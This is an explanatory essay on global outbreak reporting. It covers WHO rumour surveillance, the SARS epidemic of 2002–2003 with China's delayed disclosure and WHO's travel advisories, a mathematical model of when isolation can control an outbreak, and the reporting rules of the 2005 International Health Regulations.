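False rumours were rare on WHO's weekly list partly because the team had already filtered it. They are much more common during a scare. In January 2004 doctors in Vietnam found people infected with H5N1, an influenza strain that normally infects only birds. WHO's Western Pacific office appointed an officer to look for rumours of other outbreaks in people or animals. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005) examines the 40 rumours the office identified between 20 January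 and 26 February.

Only nine of the 40 rumours were true: eight of the 16 about animals and one of the 24 about people. The one about people was that some people in Laos who had eaten chicken had died, but they had died of natural causes.

The office took an average of 9.3 days to disprove a false rumour and 2.7 days to confirm a true one. A single positive test can confirm an outbreak, but ruling one out may require officials to find every suspected patient and wait for all the results. In Hong Kong it took 13 days to establish that a 14-year-old boy who had died after a trip to Guangdong had neither influenza A nor SARS. False rumours accounted for about 92 per cent of the total waiting time for all 40 rumours.

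Samaan and colleagues do not estimate the cost of this work. National health authorities did much of it, since they had to satisfy WHO that they had investigated properly, and some of them were dealing with real outbreaks at the same time. Leaving a false rumour uncorrected could take up even more resources. After Reuters reported that pigs in Vietnam had tested positive for H5N1, WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publicly corrected the story the next day. Without the correction, health authorities might have started investigating people with influenza symptoms who had been in contact with pigs. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* notes that false rumours can also lead to unwarranted sanctions, mainly against developing countries that lack the means to disprove them quickly.

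Samaan and colleagues recommend a broad case definition early in an outbreak, despite the false alarms it brings. This seems right for a virus that might cause a pandemic, because missing the first cluster of human infections could do far more harm than 31 unnecessary investigations.

### The effect on governments

Heymann and Rodier, who both worked at WHO, argue that electronic news was making governments less reluctant to report outbreaks, since word was likely to get out anyway. ProMED and GPHIN must have made hidden outbreaks easier to discover, but nobody knows by how much.

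Uganda told WHO about Ebola in October 2000 as soon as it detected the first suspected cases, and an international team arrived within 24 hours. WHO published 42 updates over the next five months, and Uganda's borders stayed open throughout. In 2004, by contrast, the day after tests confirmed H5N1 in ducks in Guangxi, China, a newspaper reported that 48 countries had banned Chinese poultry. Samaan and colleagues consider such bans crucial to stopping the virus, and they may be right, but farmers lose just as much money when a ban is justified.

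*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* is much less hopeful, and claims that modern surveillance systems do nothing to improve a country's incentives to report. "Nothing" is too strong, because a government that expects exposure has less to gain from hiding an outbreak. The article also argues, more convincingly, that countries with little incentive to report will not carry out surveillance effectively. A government that would rather not know about an outbreak can leave its clinics without tests, and GPHIN may then have no news to find.

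### The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network

Outside help can also make reporting worthwhile. In the earlier invented example of a government deciding whether to report a $100 million outbreak, help worth more than $50 million would make reporting cheaper than hiding, even if outsiders discovered only half of hidden outbreaks.

International help during outbreaks in the 1990s was sometimes chaotic. In April 2000 WHO and dozens of other institutions founded the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) to coordinate it. By the end of 2024 GOARN had more than 310 members, including health ministries, laboratories, universities, UN agencies and medical charities.

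Salmon and Effler (2025), in *Twenty-four years of response*, explain how the network answers a country's request for help. The country works out with WHO what it needs, for example two epidemiologists and a laboratory scientist for six weeks. WHO sends the request to a contact person at each member institution, who looks for suitable staff to offer. WHO then arranges the chosen expert's briefing and deployment, which usually lasts four to six weeks. The expert's employer keeps paying the salary and finds someone to cover the work at home. WHO has supplied or raised much of the network's other funding.

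Response teams go only where a government has invited them, and they have no powers of their own. National health authorities remain in charge of the response, while WHO coordinates the foreign experts under terms the authorities have agreed in advance. Twenty-two partners sent 120 professional staff to help with the Ebola outbreak in Uganda. WHO's protocols for such missions set out a chain of command, partly to prevent anyone from collecting samples of a lethal virus in the confusion and later using them to cause harm.

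GOARN deployed 3,635 experts between 2000 and 2024, for a total of about 121,000 days. Each expert served about 33 days on average, and an average of only 13 were in the field at any one time. The network can strengthen a country's response but cannot replace it, and its members may be unable to spare anyone if the same outbreak reaches their own countries.

In May 2001, the Assembly adopted a resolution that allowed WHO to use information about outbreaks from unofficial sources, as its staff had already been doing for four years. The resolution did not oblige governments to answer WHO's questions or admit a field team, and the revision of the Regulations was unfinished when a new kind of pneumonia appeared in southern China in late 2002.

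## The SARS outbreak of 2002–2003

The new pneumonia was severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Patients developed a high fever and muscle aches, and some later needed a ventilator. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* gives a final count of 8,096 cases and 774 deaths, and 1,706 of the patients were health workers. WHO removed 325 Taiwanese cases from an earlier total, but WHO had too little laboratory information on 135 of them, including 101 people who died, so the true toll may be somewhat larger.

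The first known patient fell ill in southern China on 16 November 2002. WHO issued its first global alert 116 days later, on 12 March 2003, and declared the outbreak contained 115 days after that, on 5 July. The virus spread partly because WHO misread an early signal, Chinese officials withheld information, and hospitals were unprepared for a contagious pneumonia.

### A correct answer about influenza

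In late November 2002 GPHIN, the Canadian news-monitoring network, picked up media reports of an influenza outbreak in mainland China. An American surveillance network noticed similar reports about Beijing and Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province. *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (Heymann and Rodier, 2004) recounts that WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 5 and 11 December. They replied on 12 December that China's influenza surveillance sites had examined 23 influenza viruses, that all but one were type B, a common seasonal kind, and that the number of cases was normal for the time of year.

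WHO found this reassuring, and as far as anyone knows it was true. Investigators later concluded that Guangdong had simultaneous outbreaks of influenza and SARS that November. But typing influenza viruses could not have revealed SARS, because a patient who had only SARS had no influenza virus to type. To detect SARS, WHO would have had to ask how many people had pneumonia that laboratory tests could not explain.

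It is unclear whether anyone could have answered that in December. The early SARS patients were in small clusters across several municipalities, with no obvious connection, and few health workers had caught the disease. GPHIN could not help much either because it did not yet search Chinese-language sources, according to *SARS and Population Health Technology* (Eysenbach, 2003).

### What Chinese officials withheld

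On 10 February 2003, WHO's Beijing office received an email about an infectious disease in Guangdong that had reportedly killed more than 100 people. The next day Guangzhou's health bureau told the press that an unusual pneumonia had been spreading in the city for over a month, with more than 100 cases. The Chinese health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to WHO the same day. It then added that it needed no help from WHO and that the outbreak dated back to 16 November and was coming under control.

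*SARS and Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Heymann 2006) describes the following weeks. WHO did not have full access to China's data, and on 11 March its Director-General told the Chinese government that several member states were worried about the lack of information. On 19 March the ministry announced that chlamydia, a common bacterium, had caused the Guangdong outbreak. It soon raised its count of cases through the end of February to 792, and on 28 March it acknowledged that the disease was probably SARS.

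China began issuing daily reports in early April, when Beijing had 29 declared cases. That month Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that the city's hospitals had far more patients than the health ministry admitted, and the government removed the health minister and Beijing's mayor. By late April Beijing was reporting more than 100 new cases a day, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*.

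Some of this may have been error or weak administration. In April, a Beijing laboratory was still finding chlamydia in samples from dead patients, so the ministry may have believed its own announcement. Chinese officials also told WHO that their laws required provinces to cooperate with the central government only on yellow fever, cholera and plague. The International Health Regulations covered the same three diseases, so China had no international duty to report SARS.

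These excuses do not apply to the weeks before 11 February. Officials in Guangzhou could have warned hospitals in Hong Kong, a short train ride away, that a pneumonia was spreading to medical staff without knowing its cause.

### The hotel and the hospitals

On 21 February, a doctor from southern China checked into a hotel in Hong Kong (Akova, 2003, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)*). He was already ill and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Hanoi, Singapore, Toronto and hospitals in Hong Kong. One of these guests, an American businessman, entered a Hanoi hospital on 26 February. Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor working in Vietnam, examined him, helped raise the alarm and later died of SARS.

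WHO's fear that an influenza pandemic was starting helped it notice the Hanoi case. The week the doctor arrived, laboratories found H5N1 avian influenza in a Hong Kong father and son who had just returned from Fujian province. WHO activated its emergency plans, so health officials across Asia were watching closely for severe respiratory illness, although they expected a different virus.

By early March doctors in Hanoi and Hong Kong were reporting severe illness among their colleagues. WHO issued its first alert on 12 March, after 55 cases had been recognised, most of them in hospitals in Hong Kong, Hanoi and Singapore, according to its *Disease Outbreak News* (2003). On 15 March, with more than 150 suspected cases, WHO issued a second alert that gave the disease a name and a case definition. A month after the first alert there were about 3,000 cases in 20 countries.

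SARS spread widely in hospitals. Patients became more infectious as they grew sicker, so they were often most infectious while nurses and doctors were caring for them. In Vietnam, 36 of the 63 patients were health workers. According to experts who met in Kuala Lumpur in June 2003, protective measures generally worked when staff used them consistently, but many hospitals needed better training, isolation rooms and properly fitted masks (Bell, Jenkins and Hall, 2003, *World Health Organization Global Conference on Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*). Even the wealthy health systems of Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto had large hospital outbreaks.

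Most people with SARS infected no one, while a few infected dozens, according to *Clinical and epidemiological predictors of transmission in Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)*. At Amoy Gardens, a Hong Kong housing estate, investigators traced 321 infections to one man with diarrhoea and blamed faulty drains for much of the spread.

WHO argued in April 2003 that the alerts had made a large difference. All the most severe outbreaks had begun before 12 March. Another 22 countries found their first case after that date, and all but one had little or no further transmission. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because most imported cases would have infected nobody even without a warning. But it would be surprising if 21 of the 22 countries had avoided further spread by luck alone, and hospitals plausibly did better once they knew to isolate feverish travellers on arrival.

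### Eleven laboratories

Over the weekend of 15–16 March, WHO staff telephoned leading virus laboratories and asked them to look for the cause together. Eleven laboratories in nine countries agreed. *A multicentre collaboration to investigate the cause of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (Stöhr, 2003) describes a network modelled partly on WHO's existing influenza network.

The scientists held a daily teleconference. On a secure website they posted electron microscope pictures, instructions for laboratory tests, the short pieces of genetic code those tests needed, and their results, including negative ones. They also sent each other samples so that several laboratories could test the same patient's samples by different methods. Because they were academic rivals, they agreed in advance that members could use shared data only for the joint project, and that nobody could pass a finding to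 outsiders without the consent of the laboratory that made it. WHO kept the laboratory results separate from official case counts to avoid publicly contradicting governments.

The first lead on the cause of SARS was misleading. On 18 March, German scientists saw particles that looked like a paramyxovirus, a member of the family that includes measles. A Hong Kong laboratory had found uncertain signs of human metapneumovirus, which virologists at the time placed in the same family. The Rotterdam laboratory that had discovered metapneumovirus sent a car to Frankfurt overnight to collect samples, and by 21 March the laboratory had found no metapneumovirus in them.

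That same day, scientists at Hong Kong University reported that they had grown a virus from two patients. SARS patients had rising levels of antibodies to it, while blood donated long before the outbreak had none. Within two more days, an American laboratory had identified the virus as a coronavirus, part of a family then known to cause mainly colds in people.

The network still had to show that the coronavirus caused SARS, because some patients also carried metapneumovirus. In April a Dutch laboratory infected monkeys with the coronavirus, metapneumovirus or both. The coronavirus alone caused the full disease, while metapneumovirus alone caused a runny nose. WHO announced the result on 16 April, a month after the network began. By then the network had grown to 13 laboratories in 10 countries, according to WHO's *SARS virus identified*.

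Scientists had taken almost two years after the first AIDS report to publish a description of HIV. They identified the SARS virus faster partly because genetic methods had improved, and partly because patients carried large amounts of virus soon after infection, which made SARS easier to study. Sharing negative results also saved time, since a laboratory working alone might have spent weeks on metapneumovirus before learning that others could not find it.

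Identifying the virus did little to contain the outbreak. One antibody test was reliable only from about the twentieth day of illness and another from about the tenth, and genetic tests missed many infections. Doctors still had to rely on symptoms, travel and contact with other patients to decide whom to isolate.

### Travel advice without clear authority

WHO's advice to travellers became stricter as the virus spread. On 15 March it asked travellers and airlines to watch for symptoms. On 27 March it recommended that affected areas screen departing air passengers. On 2 April it advised people to postpone all but essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and on 23 April it extended this advice to Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto.

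WHO's authority to do any of this was doubtful. Fidler (2003), in *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control*, points out that neither the International Health Regulations nor WHO's constitution expressly allowed it to issue global alerts. WHO officials later said they had relied on the Regulations, but Fidler has the better argument, since SARS was not one of the three diseases the Regulations listed.

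David Heymann, who directed WHO's work on infectious diseases, later called the morning of 15 March the most difficult time. It was a Saturday, and the staff had to decide on the alert before they could consult governments or WHO's advisory bodies. He feared that other countries would reject it, but none did, and no government refused to report cases on the ground that the Regulations did not cover SARS.

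Fidler thinks governments understood that they could no longer keep news of an outbreak from spreading, which made it more important for someone to coordinate the response. Governments also had simpler reasons to go along. The advice was addressed to travellers and bound no government. The disease was frightening and had no reliable test or specific treatment. Each travel advisory hurt one or two places, while every other country hoped to be safer because of it.

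In May 2003 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to continue issuing alerts after informing the government concerned. This gave WHO political support but no new legal power, because Assembly resolutions do not bind member states. WHO's staff had proposed wording that would have let a team investigate inside a country after only informing its government. The Assembly left that wording out and did not adopt binding rules until 2005.

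### Toronto's objections

Canada was the only country to protest formally, and it disputed the advice about Toronto without challenging WHO's right to give advice. The fullest account is the SARS Commission's *WHO Travel Advisory*, a chapter from the final report of Ontario's public inquiry.

Canadian officials complained that WHO had not consulted them before announcing its advice. A WHO official told the Commission that an email had gone to the federal government in advance but had been misdirected or overlooked. The Commission could not confirm this. The Canadian officials also believed that the outbreak was already fading. One expert recalled telling a colleague on 22 April, the night before WHO's announcement, that the outbreak was over.

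They also objected to WHO's criteria, which included at least 60 current cases, spread in the community and the export of cases to other countries. Nobody had tested whether these predicted danger to travellers. Sixty cases mean something different in a small town and in a city of several million, and WHO had not defined community spread, so it was unclear whether a nurse infecting her husband at home would count. Of the six people thought to have carried SARS out of Canada, only one was a visitor returning home, so keeping visitors away would have done little about the other five. Singapore had 189 cases to Toronto's 140 and a similar epidemic curve, yet WHO did not advise against travel to Singapore.

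WHO replied that Canada had exported cases and had patients with no known source of infection, both signs of poor control. WHO officials denied that politics had played any part. They also had incomplete information, and Canada was largely responsible for that. Ontario and the federal government had no working system for sharing data, and federal officials often learned about new cases from the province's daily press conference.

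The criticism of the criteria seems right, but the claim that the outbreak was over was wrong, and WHO soon made a similar mistake. After Ontario's health minister flew to Geneva with a group of experts, WHO withdrew its advice, effective 30 April. Hospitals relaxed their precautions while the virus was still spreading unnoticed among patients and staff at North York General Hospital, and a second outbreak became obvious in late May. Toronto eventually had more than 250 cases and 38 deaths, according to USINFO (2003), a US government news service.

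The Commission puts the city's economic loss at $950 million. That estimate comes from a study of the effects of SARS as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the loss was due to one week of travel advice. Canada had reported its cases, though untidily, and suffered economically for it, much as India had after the plague scare of 1994. WHO acknowledged that Toronto's experience might lead other countries to report less openly next time.

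### Why isolation could stop SARS

Health workers contained SARS without a vaccine or an effective drug, mainly by isolating patients and by tracing and quarantining their contacts. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) used a mathematical model to study when such measures can work, and compared SARS with HIV and two other infections.

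The model depends on two properties of a disease. The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. The other property, θ, is the share of this transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never develop them. If isolation prevents a share ε of the transmission that would happen after symptoms begin, the new reproduction number is:

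R = R₀[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)]

The first term in the brackets, θ, is transmission that isolation cannot prevent, because nobody yet knows that the person is ill. The second is transmission that still occurs after symptoms appear, for example when a patient stays at home or a nurse has no mask. An outbreak shrinks if R is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that R₀ is 3 and isolation prevents 90 per cent of transmission after symptoms begin (ε = 0.9). If only a tenth of transmission happens before symptoms (θ = 0.1), then R = 3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.57. A hundred patients infect 57 people, who infect about 32, and the outbreak dies out. If nine-tenths of transmission happens before symptoms (θ = 0.9), then R = 3 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 2.73. Isolation is just as effective, but a hundred patients now infect 273 people, who infect about 745.

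Even perfect isolation (ε = 1) reduces R only to R₀θ, so it can stop an outbreak only if θ is less than 1/R₀. This means that each infected person must infect fewer than one other, on average, before symptoms begin.

Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities from published studies:

| Infection | R₀ | Transmission before or without symptoms (θ) |
|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong; just over 1 to 7 in a wider estimate | below 11% |
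| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% |
| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30–50% |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | above 80% |

The estimate of θ for SARS comes from measurements of how much virus patients carried, which peaked five to ten days after they fell ill. Fraser and colleagues chose assumptions that maximised θ and still got only 11 per cent. Investigators had not confirmed any transmission from people without symptoms. With θ at 11 per cent and 90 per cent effective isolation, the formula gives R = 0.8 when R₀ is 4. At the top of the wider range, where R₀ is 7, R would be about 1.4, so health workers would need to trace contacts as well or isolate patients more effectively.

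HIV has a similar R₀ but a much higher θ, since people can pass it on for years before they develop AIDS. Isolation here means that patients stop having unprotected sex or sharing needles once they know they are ill. If θ is 80 per cent, even perfect compliance cannot control the epidemic when R₀ is above 1.25. Fraser and colleagues conclude that isolation, even with contact tracing, would have done little to control the early HIV epidemic. They did not model tracing backwards from patients to the people who had infected them, which might have helped more. Their conclusion also applies only when there is no blood test and health workers have to wait for symptoms.

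The model also assumes that everyone in a community mixes equally, although a few people caused much of the SARS epidemic. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* challenges the idea that more transmission before symptoms always makes a disease harder to control. If officials know only how fast cases are growing, earlier transmission means that each generation of infections takes less time, so each person must be infecting fewer others. This objection matters less when comparing SARS with HIV, because their values of θ differ so much. In a 2026 review, *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues still treat R₀ and θ as a useful rule of thumb, but add many other factors, such as how distinctive the symptoms are and how quickly each infection leads to the next.

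### How much was due to the virus

Containment was possible because of the nature of the SARS virus. The same institutions probably could not have contained a virus with HIV's long period without symptoms, because by the time doctors recognised patients from WHO's case definition, those patients would already have infected most of the people they were ever going to infect.

But SARS did not stop by itself. It spread for nearly four months before the first alert, and it returned in Toronto when hospitals relaxed their precautions. If each case infects three others on average (R₀ = 3) and a tenth of transmission occurs without symptoms (θ = 0.1), isolation has to prevent about three-quarters of transmission after symptoms just to keep the outbreak from growing. Delay makes this harder, because people who wait at home with a fever can infect others before they are isolated. If late admission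 to hospital raised the share of transmission that isolation misses (the effective θ) from 0.1 to 0.4, then even 90 per cent effective isolation would leave R at about 1.4, and the outbreak would keep growing. In Hong Kong the delay between first symptoms and admission shortened during the epidemic, after public announcements urged people to seek care early.

The institutions that helped find and isolate patients quickly therefore deserve most of the credit: WHO, which issued the alert and case definition, the health departments that traced contacts, and the hospitals once they had learned to protect their staff. The evidence for the travel advice is much weaker. Bell and colleagues report that participants at the Kuala Lumpur meeting wanted further study of border screening and recommendations to travellers, and that some valued such measures mainly because they restored public confidence.

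The response also depended on the outbreak staying fairly small. The experts in Kuala Lumpur judged that many of the systems that had controlled SARS had too little capacity to be sustainable. A few thousand more patients, or a large outbreak in a country with few isolation wards, might have overwhelmed them, even though the virus was comparatively easy to control.

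## The reporting rules adopted in 2005

The World Health Assembly finished its ten-year revision of the International Health Regulations (IHR) on 23 May 2005, and the new text took effect on 15 June 2007. It replaced the list of three diseases with a duty to assess any event that might endanger other countries, and it gave WHO legal authority for much of what its staff had improvised during SARS. Like the earlier rules, it bound every member state that did not object within a set period, this time 18 months. Guénaël Rodier, who directed WHO's work on the regulations, explained in *New rules on international public health security* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2007) that SARS had made an existing project urgent.

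### Any disease from any source

WHO's *International Health Regulations* (IHR 2005) define disease as any illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that could do people significant harm. They define an event as an appearance of disease or an occurrence that could lead to it. A chemical leak or a batch of poisoned food can therefore count as an event before anyone falls ill.

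Governments must report events that may constitute a *public health emergency of international concern* (PHEIC). A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. A government only has to judge that an event might meet this definition, and WHO's Director-General decides whether it does and can formally declare a PHEIC. Baker and Fidler call the wider range of reportable events possibly the most important advance in the new surveillance system. They expected that most reported events would never become a PHEIC.

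### From the clinic to WHO

Annex 1 of the regulations sets out what each level of a health system must be able to do. Local health workers must be able to detect more illness or death than expected for the time and place, and report it immediately. Provincial officials confirm the reports and pass urgent ones to the national government, which must be able to assess them within 48 hours of receiving them. If the event may be a PHEIC, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A *notification* is a formal report made within a set time to the authority entitled to receive it.

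Each country sends the notification through its *national focal point*, an office that WHO must be able to reach at all times. This office also gathers information from hospitals, ports and other ministries, and passes WHO's messages on to them. It should prevent mishaps like the one in which WHO said it had sent an email about Toronto and Canadian officials said they had not seen it.

The 48-hour limit for assessment is weaker than it looks because it appears only in Annex 1, as an ability that countries must have. Article 6, which contains the duty to notify, sets no time limit for the assessment. India, Russia, the United States and others proposed adding the 48 hours to Article 6 (WHO, 2023), but the article still contains only the 24-hour limit after the 2024 amendments, according to a copy of the text from the Council of the European Union. Rodier said that a proper assessment usually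 takes five or six days.

Countries also decide for themselves when the 24 hours begin. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British focal point seeks approval from the health department and notifies WHO of a listed disease within 24 hours of confirming the case. If doctors strongly suspect the disease but lack laboratory confirmation, the focal point may discuss the case with WHO but does not have to. A government unsure about any event can also consult WHO in confidence under Article 8.

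None of these deadlines helps if a clinic does not recognise the disease. The regulations therefore require countries to build *core capacities*, meaning the staff, laboratories and procedures needed for detection and response. Governments had until June 2012 to do so, with two possible extensions of two years each. The regulations provided no money for this. Rodier suggested that health ministries look to security budgets, arguing that governments keep paying for tanks they never use but would cut the budget of an empty hospital. Baker and Fidler predicted that weak local and provincial services would limit the system's sensitivity more than weak national ones.

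### When the report comes from someone else

Article 9 settled the old argument over newspapers and rumours by allowing WHO to use reports from any source, but WHO must ask the government concerned to verify a report before acting on it. The government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide whatever public-health information it has. WHO must offer to help assess the risk. If the government refuses the offer, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is large enough to justify this.

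A country that finds an imported case must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours. WHO can thus learn of an outbreak that the country where the infection began has not reported.

The regulations reward a government that reports first. Under Article 11, WHO generally may not share a government's notification with other states until, for example, the Director-General has declared a PHEIC, WHO has confirmed international spread, or the country cannot contain the outbreak by itself. News that reaches WHO through unofficial sources does not have this protection. A government that notifies WHO of a small outbreak and controls it quickly may therefore lose no trade or tourism.

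### The decision instrument in Annex 2

Annex 2 contains a flow chart for deciding which events to report. It works as an *escalation trigger*, a condition under which officials must pass an incident to a higher or international authority.

Officials must notify WHO of even one case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. WHO guidance defines a case of each.

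For some other diseases officials must always work through four questions, because these diseases have spread internationally before. They are cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg, and diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue. The same questions apply to any other event that might concern other countries, including one with an unknown cause:

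1. Is the public health impact of the event serious? Signs include an unusually large number of cases or deaths, infections among health workers, and a need for outside help.
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? It is if the cause is unknown, or if the disease is strange for that place, season or group of people.
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread? Officials look for links to similar events abroad, recent travel by patients and heavy international traffic in the area.
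4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade? Past bans over similar events suggest that there is, as do enquiries from foreign officials or journalists.

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Otherwise it doesn't have to, but officials should reassess the event as they learn more. The result depends on the place as well as the disease. Rodier pointed out that scattered cholera cases are ordinary in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, while an outbreak in Scandinavia would call for notification.

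Oddly, the question about restrictions gives a government a stronger duty to report when it expects other countries to ban its exports.

### Guangdong and Los Angeles

Neither SARS nor AIDS was on any list when doctors first noticed it, so both are fair tests of the four questions. The table applies the questions to what officials knew at the time.

| Question | Guangdong, early February 2003 | Los Angeles, June 1981 |
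|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes: about 300 cases, five deaths and infected hospital staff | Arguable: five patients, two of whom had died |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes: a pneumonia with no known cause | Yes: a lung infection that healthy young men almost never get |
| Risk of international spread? | Probably: a busy province next to Hong Kong | No clear sign: the patients had no known contacts in common |
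| Risk of restrictions? | Probably: other countries had shut out India over plague in 1994 | No |
| Notify WHO? | Yes | Yes, if officials consider five cases serious |

Annex 2 would have been easy to apply in Guangdong, because officials could have answered yes to the questions about seriousness and unusualness without knowing anything about the virus. But the Chinese health ministry told WHO about the outbreak on 11 February 2003, so Annex 2 would have made that report earlier only by the length of time officials had withheld the figures.

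The new rules would have mattered more over the next month. The ministry told WHO in February that it needed no help. Under the 2005 regulations it would have had to keep sending case counts and laboratory results, and if it still refused help, WHO could have warned other governments. The doctor who infected guests at the Hong Kong hotel arrived ten days after the ministry's report. A warning in those ten days might have persuaded hospitals in Hong Kong and Hanoi to isolate patients with unexplained pneumonia sooner, though it would not have kept him out of the hotel. WHO would still have had to decide that the risk justified a warning while China was saying that the outbreak was coming under control.

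A 24-hour deadline would not have helped in December 2002, because WHO had asked about influenza and would probably have received the same reassuring answer sooner.

The Los Angeles cases are harder to judge. They were plainly unusual, so whether the rules would have required a report depends on whether their impact was serious. An official could call it serious because two of the five men had died and nobody knew why, or not serious because Los Angeles had millions of residents and only five known patients. The first answer seems better, because that is a very high death rate for previously healthy young men.

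A notification in June 1981 would mainly have let WHO ask other countries whether their doctors were seeing similar patients. It would have added little to the CDC's own bulletin, which any health ministry could read.

Officials could not have used Annex 2 to detect HIV in Kinshasa decades earlier, because its questions apply only to an event they have already identified. The Annex 1 duty to detect deaths above the expected level comes closer, but a slow epidemic also raises the level that officials expect. If deaths at a hospital rose by 3 per cent a year and staff compared each year with the average of the previous five, the latest figure would always be about 9 per cent above that average. In a hospital with around 100 such deaths a year, chance alone often causes a difference of 10 per cent, so nobody would have reason to investigate, even though deaths would double in 24 years.

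Baker and Fidler recognised this limit and listed unknown microbes that spread without symptoms among the technical obstacles to the new system. They suggested better diagnostic tests and *syndromic surveillance*, which tracks symptoms before doctors have a diagnosis.

### How well the instrument sorts events

In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues tested Annex 2 on real events. They worked backwards from the most recent events in a list of 335 emerging-disease events from 1940 to 2004 until they had enough, which left 175 after exclusions. One investigator answered the four questions for each event, using only information available when it happened.

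Three experts then judged the same events in hindsight, without knowing the investigator's answers or one another's. For each event, they scored how far they agreed with four statements: it was serious, it was unusual, it spread internationally, and it led to restrictions. If their combined scores supported at least two of these statements, the event counted as a true international concern.

The experts identified 46 such events, and the investigator would have reported 44 of them, a sensitivity of 95.6 per cent. But he would also have reported 80 of the other 129 events. *Specificity*, the proportion of unimportant events that officials correctly leave unreported, was only 38 per cent. Just over a third of the 124 events he would have reported were true concerns.

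The investigator's answers matched the experts' verdict on seriousness for only 49.7 per cent of events, and on unusualness for 58.3 per cent. They matched much more often on international spread (81.1 per cent) and restrictions (96 per cent). This is a problem for the Los Angeles cases, where the decision to notify depends entirely on the questions about seriousness and unusualness.

The experts agreed fairly well in their overall judgement of past events, with an *intraclass correlation* of 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement. Only one investigator applied Annex 2, so the study cannot show whether officials in different countries would reach the same decision about a new event.

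Edelstein and colleagues argue that false alarms are worth tolerating in order to miss so few real emergencies, at least while governments make few notifications. This seems right, especially since WHO can assess a notification in confidence. The false-alarm rate may also be lower in practice, because officials would not run obviously minor events through the questions. Baker and Fidler describe an earlier British test in which investigators applied a draft of the instrument to 30 events from a national bulletin. The draft selected 12, including all those the investigators considered potential PHEICs.

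Every event in the study had already been recognised and written about, so the 95.6 per cent sensitivity does not cover epidemics that doctors have not yet noticed. The study also could not reproduce the political and economic pressure on a government that has to decide whether to report.

### Declaring an emergency

Before declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General consults the country where the event is happening. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the question goes to an *Emergency Committee*, a group of outside experts the Director-General selects. If they do agree, the committee still advises on what other countries should do. At least one member should be an expert the affected country nominated. That country may present its case to the committee but cannot delay the meeting, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

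The Director-General then issues *temporary recommendations*, which can advise countries to screen travellers, trace contacts, quarantine people or refuse entry, or to take no special measures. They must not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative that would protect health equally well. They are not binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026) notes that amendments in 2024 added a further category, the "pandemic emergency".

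Countries may take stricter measures than WHO recommends if they have scientific grounds. If the measures keep out travellers or goods, or delay them for more than 24 hours, the country must explain its reasons to WHO within 48 hours and review the measures within three months. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

Temporary recommendations cannot continue beyond the second annual Assembly after the declaration, which makes them a poor fit for a slow epidemic. If the Director-General had declared AIDS a PHEIC in July 1981, the recommendations would have expired in May 1983, about when scientists published the first description of the virus. WHO can issue *standing recommendations* for continuing risks, but these are also non-binding.

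### What the rules took from SARS and from HIV

The provisions on verification, refusal of help and emergency declarations respond most clearly to SARS. WHO no longer has to stretch its authority to issue an alert, and a government in Canada's position has a right to be heard.

The broad definition of disease and the four questions correct the older rules' failure to cover HIV. A government that finds a cluster of patients with an unknown fatal illness can no longer decline to report it because the disease is not on the list.

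The regulations also respond to the way governments treated people with HIV. States must respect travellers' dignity and human rights, keep their health information confidential and generally obtain consent before a medical examination. They may not normally require a blood test or other invasive examination as a condition of entry. But this limit does not cover people seeking temporary or permanent residence, so a country could still require immigrants to take an HIV test.

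No provision in the regulations deals well with HIV as a *standing condition*, meaning a continuing harm spread over a large population, with no single event marking its start or end. WHO's *Emergencies* (2019) describes the purpose of the regulations as preventing and responding to "acute public health risks". Kirchhelle and Podolsky trace this emphasis to the sanitary conferences, and argue that international health rules have consistently aimed to stop individual microbes from crossing borders. To measure a slow epidemic, countries still need something like the antenatal surveys, which the regulations do not specifically require.

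### No police and no fines

The main criticism of the 2005 rules is that a government faces no penalty for failing to report. States are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or ask the Director-General to mediate. Arbitration is available only if both sides have accepted it, and a dispute with WHO itself goes to the World Health Assembly. The lack of a penalty is not unusual. *Implementation and Compliance in International Law* (2023) points out that international law has no central means of enforcement and that most global health agreements contain no provisions on compliance.

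Rodier accepted that there were "no police or fines" but argued that hiding outbreaks had become pointless. A government might hide one for a day or two, he said, but after a week this was "virtually impossible" because journalists, charities or laboratories would tell WHO. The government would then lose trade anyway and gain a reputation for dishonesty.

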